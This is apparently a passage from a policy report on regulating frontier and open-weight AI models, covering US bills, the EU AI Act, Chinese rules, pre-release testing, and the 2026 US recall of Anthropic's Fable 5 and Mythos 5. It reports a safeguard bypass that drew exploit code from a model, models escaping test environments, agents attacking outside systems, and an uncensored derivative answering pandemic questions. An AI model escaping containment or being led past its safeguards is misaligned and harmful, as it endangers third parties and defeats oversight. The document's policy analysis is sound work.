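The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026. Like SB 53, the draft applied its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how it also included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed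 for frontier safety, but thought the harm from overriding state laws would outweigh the benefits of the rest.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that this was only seven weeks after the draft. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date, whereas competing verifiers could keep up with the technology. Competition might work if verifiers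 compete on accuracy, but developers would be tempted to hire the most lenient one.

By 4 December there were three major proposals. The AI policy newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

They differ in what happens before a release:

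- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have no fixed federal standard to meet before publishing a model.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

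Schiff's approach fits open weights best because the developer has to wait for an answer before releasing them. A power to block releases works for open weights only if the regulator learns of the danger in time. Evaluators inside the companies might give that warning, since they could see results as staff produced them, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace AISI measured, open-weight models would match today's best hosted models at hacking well before then.

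None of the three proposals is law, and any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be introduced again. The three proposals would also raise a free speech question, because the First Amendment to the US constitution makes courts very suspicious of a "prior restraint", an official act that stops people from publishing something in advance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, but they class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A law with a narrow definition of danger and a quick route to a judge would be easier to defend than one that left the decision to an official's discretion.

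### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, a term that mostly covers foundation models. Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its design and use, do not have to prepare the technical documents that other providers keep for regulators and customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

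These exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk, which the act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users.

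The power to designate smaller models matters for open weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is plausible for the chips it used, the total was

2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

That is under a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's, so an efficient developer could publish a capable model without reaching either. The European Commission could still designate the model, but only once it knew about it, which might be after release.

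Once a model poses systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to open models as well as hosted ones, because publishing weights for download, even for free, counts as placing the model on the market.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. A company that signs the code decides beforehand what level of risk it will accept, with a safety margin, and proceeds with a model only if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must act before going further, and can add safeguards and reassess the model, restrict the release, or not release the model. The code also normally requires outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot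 find a suitable evaluator.

This is the clearest stopping rule in any of the major jurisdictions, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its model exceeds that level. The company sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing these rules, by the time of release. In some cases it can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. If the model is open-weight, the office might find a serious mistake in the report only after copies have spread widely. A better rule for open-weight models would require the full report some weeks before the company publishes the weights.

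Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta, which had published some of the most widely used open-weight models, refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes, have a model withdrawn, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The "digital omnibus" of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but would not move the August 2026 date. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

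Any enforcement case is at most four months old, so there is little evidence of how willing the office is to act. The first real test may come when a company outside Europe publishes weights that the office considers too dangerous. A fine would be a weak threat to a company with few European sales, although the €15 million figure keeps it from being trivial.

### China

Since August 2023, China's interim measures for generative AI have required providers to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator can therefore delay a service by withholding registration.

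The tests focus on the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass them and still be very good at writing exploits. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, providers had to assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them about politically forbidden material, discrimination, and breaches of commercial or personal rights. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable.

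The measures also do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it as a service to the Chinese public. A company that only published weights could therefore fall outside them, but anyone who later ran the model as a public chatbot in China would have to register it. The large Chinese developers both publish weights and run public chatbots, so the regulator has influence over them even when a rule does not cover publication.

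China addresses dangerous capabilities mainly through official guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, prepared by a national standards committee under the internet regulator's direction, lists risks and suggests responses for developers and users. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, said that criminals could use open models to train harmful ones, and that flaws in open models could carry over into products built from them. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The framework can influence later standards and indicate officials' priorities, but it is not a licensing system for models. Z.AI said the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was its own decision.

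Trade policy may give governments more direct control. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

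Posting model weights for worldwide download exports them, so a Chinese licence for open-source exports could become a review before release. That will depend on which models the final list covers and how much officials examine before granting a simplified licence. Officials might also care more about keeping an advantage over the United States than about safety. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

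The Chinese government has reasons to keep any such review light. Open weights have helped Chinese companies win users around the world, and a slow licensing process would put that at risk. The Wire China reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and that the next day President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech.

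### Should governments test open and hosted models alike?

MacCarthy argues that any mandatory scheme should include open models, because a developer creates much the same risks whether or not it later decides to publish the weights. Both open and closed models have escaped their test environments. Kimi K3 did so in 2026, according to cybersecurity researchers, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic also supported mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models.

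The case for government review before release is stronger for open models, because their weights cannot be made private again once they are published. Exempting open models from testing therefore gives the least scrutiny to the releases where a mistake is hardest to fix.

Officials could run a worst-case fine-tuning test on an open model instead of testing it as released. If the result is alarming, the ease of removing the model's safeguards is a reason to hold it back. A common objection is that there is little point in testing safeguards that users can strip out, but this applies only if officials test the model as released. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or by training an imitation on their answers. This reply is only partly convincing, since a provider can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account.

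Foreign developers are a more serious problem, because an American testing law would not stop Z.AI or Moonshot from publishing weights in China, and American open-weight developers would face delays that their foreign rivals avoided. MacCarthy proposes requiring companies to comply with safety rules in order to sell any model in the United States, and negotiating common rules with China. The sales requirement could influence companies that want American customers, but it would do little to stop an attacker from downloading weights published abroad. A national law would still prevent the most dangerous domestic releases, which matters most while American companies have the strongest models.

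Nvidia and more than 25 other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to argue that open models are "defensive assets, not liabilities", as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them. The alliance's argument is a reason not to ban open models, but a much weaker reason not to test them. Testing could even support the alliance's case by showing that a particular model is safe to publish.

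#### The cost and capacity of testing

Testing could hurt small developers if it were slow or expensive. A large company can delay a release by a month more easily than a start-up can. The government could reduce this burden by screening models with a cheap test first, then running full tests at its own expense only on models near a danger threshold. Most open models would then need only a short check.

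The government also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposed testing requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The paper suggests that because there are about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

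Reviewing open-weight models would add to the agency's work, but the load would perhaps be manageable. Paskov and colleagues counted 37 families of these models over 16 months, or about 2.3 a month. If each needed a 30-day review, the agency would have two or three in progress at a time, and a quick first check would make many of these full reviews unnecessary. Finding people who can retrain a model as well as a skilled attacker would be harder, since AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

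#### Trusting the reviewer

A government could abuse the power to stop dangerous releases. The Center for American Progress warns that under the present secret arrangements, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a disliked company's model while approving a competitor's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration's "behind-closed-doors" regime looked more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor's. Trahan wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews in public.

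These are good reasons to write the power into law and limit it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a congressional override. An agency could keep its test questions secret and still publish the kinds of harm it tests for, the deadline for a decision, and its reasons for blocking a model. The developer could then challenge the decision without anyone revealing how to build a weapon.

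The same level of ability could trigger a review of both open and hosted models. Officials would then test a hosted model with its safeguards and an open one without them. If officials miss their deadline, a hosted model could be released while they finish, since its provider can still switch it off. An open model should stay private until they decide, but the developer should be able to ask a judge to order a decision, so that an agency can't block a release indefinitely by doing nothing.

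## Recalling a model after release

A government may learn that a model is dangerous only after its release. It can then order a recall, which requires the developer to withdraw the model. The US government ordered the recall of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the European Commission has had the power to order recalls since August 2026. The American order took effect within hours because customers used the models through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran.

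### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

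Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the news reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

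At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those Anthropic employed.

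Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) records losing access at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

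R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a nationality rule cannot work for a cloud service, because users sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. The order also did nothing to stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. The shutdown affected businesses that had built the models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools and automated systems that might be calling the models even if nobody had chosen them directly.

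Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after the shutdown, while some Mythos 5 partners were still waiting for access.

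*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

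Anthropic had also trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming work.

### What the two sides said

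Lutnick's first letter gave no reason for the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early account of the government's side (quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later answered questions in Congress (S&P Global, 2026).

| Question | Government side | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
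| How dangerous was the bypass? | Sacks: it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It gave access to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do |
| What happened before the order? | Sacks: officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and it refused | Officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass |
| Who assessed the risk? | Kessler: the government, independently | CAISI later tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong" |
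| What had changed by 30 June? | Lutnick: Anthropic had made the three commitments | It had added the new filter and promised closer cooperation |

Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting the one flaw. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to hinder attackers, since they could have used a competitor's model instead.

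Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. This is a strong argument about the report's examples, but Anthropic had a product to defend, and its tests did not show how far a determined attacker could have pushed the technique. The government could have challenged Anthropic's claim by publishing a summary of its own assessment without the sensitive details.

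Anthropic did not object to recalls in principle, and it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". But it warned that if officials recalled any company's model over a single narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would halt, because nobody can yet make safeguards that resist every attempt to bypass them.

It has since proposed that companies and governments judge a bypass on four criteria:

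- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first item on the list. The list would give officials a better basis for a recall than just knowing that somebody got past a filter. But Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, some of which sell models, and it does not yet include a score at which a model should be taken off the market.

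### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals of every country and identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

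Even if the models were a controlled technology, the government had to show that using them counted as exporting them. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But users of a hosted model send questions and receive answers without ever getting the weights. The Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

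The department could reply that users can train an imitation of a model on its answers, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed. The same rules exclude the compiled form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. That would be a better reason to block those answers than to ban all foreign use. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

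Two Democratic and two Republican critics in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what tests the order was based on; whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability; whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem; and who would decide when to restore access.

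At a hearing in July, Kessler said that no other departments had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler also said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order on voluntary testing.

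Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that nobody explained why the June order singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but the suspicion is hard to dispel while the government keeps its evidence secret.

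### The European Commission's recall power

The European Union's AI Act includes a recall power written for AI models. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than for models. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching more customers, while recall aims to get supplied copies returned, taken out of service or disabled.

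The Commission would normally reach a recall in steps:

1. **Informal talks.** The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with the provider the AI Office's "first tool of choice".
2. **A formal request for information.** The provider has to hand over documents such as its test results.
3. **An evaluation.** The AI Office or independent experts test the model. They can demand the weights and as much access as the provider's own employees have.
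4. **A structured dialogue.** If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.
5. **A request for measures.** The Commission asks for the restriction, withdrawal or recall.

The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 expressly requires an earlier evaluation only for a request to reduce a systemic risk. A recall has to be "necessary and appropriate", and lawyers could dispute at length what that means.

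A provider that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine, which for a large company can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest and the provider appears to have broken the act, the regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market.

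By early December 2026 nobody had reported an Article 93 order against any model, though the Commission had taken some of the earlier steps. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes the spokesman Thomas Regnier as replying that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

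The European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over lab incidents by October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. A recall would make little sense in that case, because the model has not yet been released to customers.

The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that it will move slowly. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission opened cases against X and other large platforms soon after similar powers took effect in 2023, but fined none of them in the first year. The AI Office also has few staff who can assess frontier models. During months of talks, a provider can keep a hosted model running with extra restrictions, but people can keep copying open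 weights.

### The same order against open weights

Suppose a developer had published the weights of a model like Fable 5 on 9 June and received Lutnick's letter three days later. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting about 3 million downloads a month, or 100,000 a day. At that rate, the new model would have had about 300,000 downloads before the letter arrived. Many would have been repeats by automated systems, but each would have put a working copy on a machine the developer did not control.

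| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the developer's own service | Ends nearly all use | Ends use through that service only |
| Remove the official download | There is none | Stops new downloads from that page |
| Halt updates | Unnecessary once the model is off | Works, but old copies run as before |
| Disable copies people already have | Users have none | Impossible |
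| Remove mirrors on other sites | There are none unless the weights leak | Depends on each site |
| Withdraw derivative models | The provider switches off those it hosts | Depends on whoever made or hosts each one |
| Stop foreign hosts | The provider cuts off its partners | The order may have no force abroad |
| Repair the model and restore it | Every user gets the repaired version | Users can keep the old version |

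The first three steps work because the developer can carry them out alone. They are worth taking for a dangerous model, since removal deters many casual users. But halting updates needs some care, because if the developer has trained a safer version, an order to publish nothing would leave law-abiding users with the dangerous one.

The remaining steps depend on other people. Lutnick's letter named two models and one company. A derivative model has a new name and often an anonymous publisher, and even slight retraining changes its weights, so a site that searches only for exact copies of the original file will miss it. Article 93 is similarly limited because the Commission addresses its requests to providers, not to everyone who has a copy.

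#### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team tried to recall the open-weight model WizardLM-2 by taking it down about a day after release. The model's Apache 2.0 licence let anyone copy, change and redistribute it. The team said on X that it had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. It apologised and said it would publish the model again after completing the test.

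The official pages disappeared, but people who had downloaded the weights posted them again on Hugging Face. Others compressed the model to run on ordinary computers and merged it with other models. Commercial services were still selling access to the largest version a year later. Microsoft had little legal basis for objecting, because the Apache licence grants irrevocable rights.

People who kept copies of the model had little reason to delete them, because the missing test concerned offensive language rather than weapons and no government asked the hosts to act. Sites would probably remove a model more readily if officials showed that it could help someone cause an epidemic. But Microsoft acted within about a day, faster than most governments could investigate, and still failed to recover the model.

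#### Where the law and the remedy break down

Export law is difficult to apply to open weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, but the exception for software that is already public could apply soon after their release. Reddie writes that open-weight models have so far not been subject to the controls because nobody can contain them after publication.

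Lutnick's terms for restoring Fable 5 would not fit an open-weight model either. A developer could promise to cooperate on future models, but it could not report malicious activity it cannot see or add a filter to copies on other people's machines. The order was issued because Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That reason would not fit an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. If such a bypass justifies a recall, a sufficiently capable open-weight model would meet the standard on the day of its release.

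A mistaken recall is also easier to undo for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. If the June order was an overreaction, Anthropic's customers lost access for less than three weeks, and the government could reverse the order. Officials can therefore reasonably suspend a hosted model while still unsure, provided they review the decision quickly. If they recalled an open-weight model by mistake, hospitals and companies might delete their copies and rebuild their systems, while criminals would keep using theirs.

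For open-weight models, the most useful part of the EU AI Act is probably the interim measure that keeps a model off the market, because the Commission could use it before anyone has a copy. But the Commission must first find signs that the provider has broken the act, and it may not have the provider's safety report until the weights are public.

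## Limiting harm after the weights are public

A developer that cannot recall its model has to rely mostly on other people to limit the harm. Tse and colleagues advise that if a published model moves into the red zone, the response must shift to the "ecosystem": the sites that distribute models, the companies that run them and the people who build on them. Possible victims can also prepare. Each measure below stops only some people.

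| Measure | Who acts | Whom it reaches | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform controls | Download sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope | People who look for models in the usual places | Other sites and private copies |
| Host controls | Cloud companies and services that run models for customers | Users without enough chips of their own | Their own chips, hosts abroad, stolen accounts |
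| Licence terms | The developer | Businesses that fear a lawsuit | Ignoring the terms or relabelling the model |
| Limits on business use | Governments | Companies within their jurisdiction | Using the model abroad or secretly |
| Liability | Victims and courts | Companies with money to lose | Anonymity, or having nothing to pay with |
| Criminal law | Police and prosecutors | People they can identify and arrest | Anonymity, or living out of reach |
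| Tracing derivative models | Platforms and researchers | Publicly available copies and services | Disguising a copy or keeping it private |
| Stronger defences | Software makers, hospitals, companies that make DNA | Attackers using any model | Finding weaknesses that nobody has fixed |

### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, as it had said it would. Anyone worried about the release had eleven days to test the model and knew when the weights would be published.

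The joint American and British evaluation was published on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. It found that K3 was far worse at hacking than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this area. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. From K3's one complete run, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks.

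The agencies called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluation covered only hacking, not whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon.

American officials already had several ideas for restricting Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The White House also considered letting companies host such models only if they guaranteed security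 and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation blocked all these ideas, but K3 revived interest in them.

In June 2026, shortly before K3, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The day after the K3 evaluation came out, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of American models, which Moonshot denied.

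None of these measures would have let the US government control the upload. An advisory or hosting conditions would have affected American users and hosts, and the Entity List restricts what a listed company can buy. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Z.AI was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3.

Moonshot could have stopped the release at any time before the upload. The Chinese government probably could have too, since Moonshot is under its jurisdiction. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which frontier models would face a security review and the most sensitive would stay inside China. But K3 came out while Xi Jinping was publicly encouraging open source. Hugging Face could have slowed the spread of the weights by refusing to host them, but Moonshot could have posted them elsewhere.

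The published evidence did not make a strong case for stopping K3, because several hosted models were much better at hacking and K3's advance over GLM-5.2 was moderate. The evaluation showed that governments can test a model and publish the results within a week. After DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, CAISI also tested it within a week, but Just Security reports that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

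As of early December, the United States does not seem to have banned downloading or hosting K3. In mid-November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres must identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries. The rule does not affect the weights already published, but it might make K3's successors harder to train, since the White House says Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand.

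### What platforms and hosts can do

Short of removing a model, a download platform can require users to identify themselves, put a warning on the page, or hide from search results any copies modified not to refuse requests. Those copies are an obvious place to start. MacCarthy describes one that answered when a researcher asked how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The instructions may not have worked, but a platform has little reason to promote such a model.

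There is little evidence on how much these controls reduce harm, though platforms can act in individual cases. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". By November 2023, Hugging Face had publicly listed ten takedown requests from governments and companies. These cases also show a drawback of platform controls, because a government that can get a dangerous model removed may also try to get an embarrassing one removed. Identity checks would also burden legitimate users, especially independent researchers without an institution to vouch for them.

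For the largest models, the companies that supply computing power probably matter more than the download sites. Few people own 64 specialised chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for K3. A company that runs the model for its customers can screen their requests much as the original developer would. One that only rents out machines can check its customers' identities and usually sees how much they use, but not what they ask the model, so it can't filter the answers.

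Large cloud companies seem to do little safety testing of the open models they offer. The only case Just Security found of a major provider publicly claiming to have tested a particular Chinese model was Microsoft with DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves the assessment to customers. Better checks would add cost and might block defenders, as the safeguards on hosted models did when Hugging Face was investigating its break-in.

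Host controls also become less effective as people compress models to run on fewer chips. One group's compressed versions of GLM-5.3 had 74,544 downloads by 2 September 2026, soon after Z.AI published the model, according to noze.

### What a licence can do

GLM-5.3's licence mostly follows the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with software. It adds one condition, a security review for hosting companies with annual revenue above $10 billion. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $10 billion, and offering customers fine-tuning counts as hosting. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a product for end users or only pass requests to someone else's hosted copy.

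This clause covers large companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are probably already the hosts best able to monitor their users, but a small host with no identity checks needs no review. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has an MIT licence without the condition, and noze counted 441,348 downloads of it by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the main model. The review could still be useful if Z.AI required hosts to screen for cyberattacks, but the licence does not require it to do so.

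Kimi K3's licence requires a company that runs models for others and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This threshold is 500 times lower than Z.AI's, so it applies to many more hosts. Moonshot could use these agreements to require identity checks or misuse reports, but the licence does not specify their terms, so they might concern only money.

Many popular models have licences that cannot restrict harmful use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the top 500 models. Standard open-source licences must allow use for any purpose, so a developer that wants to forbid weapons work needs a different licence. "Responsible-use" licences contain such bans, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found them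 on 12.1% of models.

A ban in a licence may restrain a company, but it won't deter someone planning a serious crime. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises publishers who need compliance to add a contract or approve each download. A developer that approves each download has some control over who gets the first copies, but gives up part of the openness it wanted.

### Restrictions that disappear from derivative models

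Even companies that want to comply may be unable to find out what the original developer prohibited. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly restrictions disappear as people build on one another's models. In October 2025 they collected records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it.

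Their program then searched the licences for restrictions, such as a prohibition near a mention of malware or surveillance. They checked it against 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled. The program found 91% of the licences with restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged did have them. The team started from 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants over up to ten generations.

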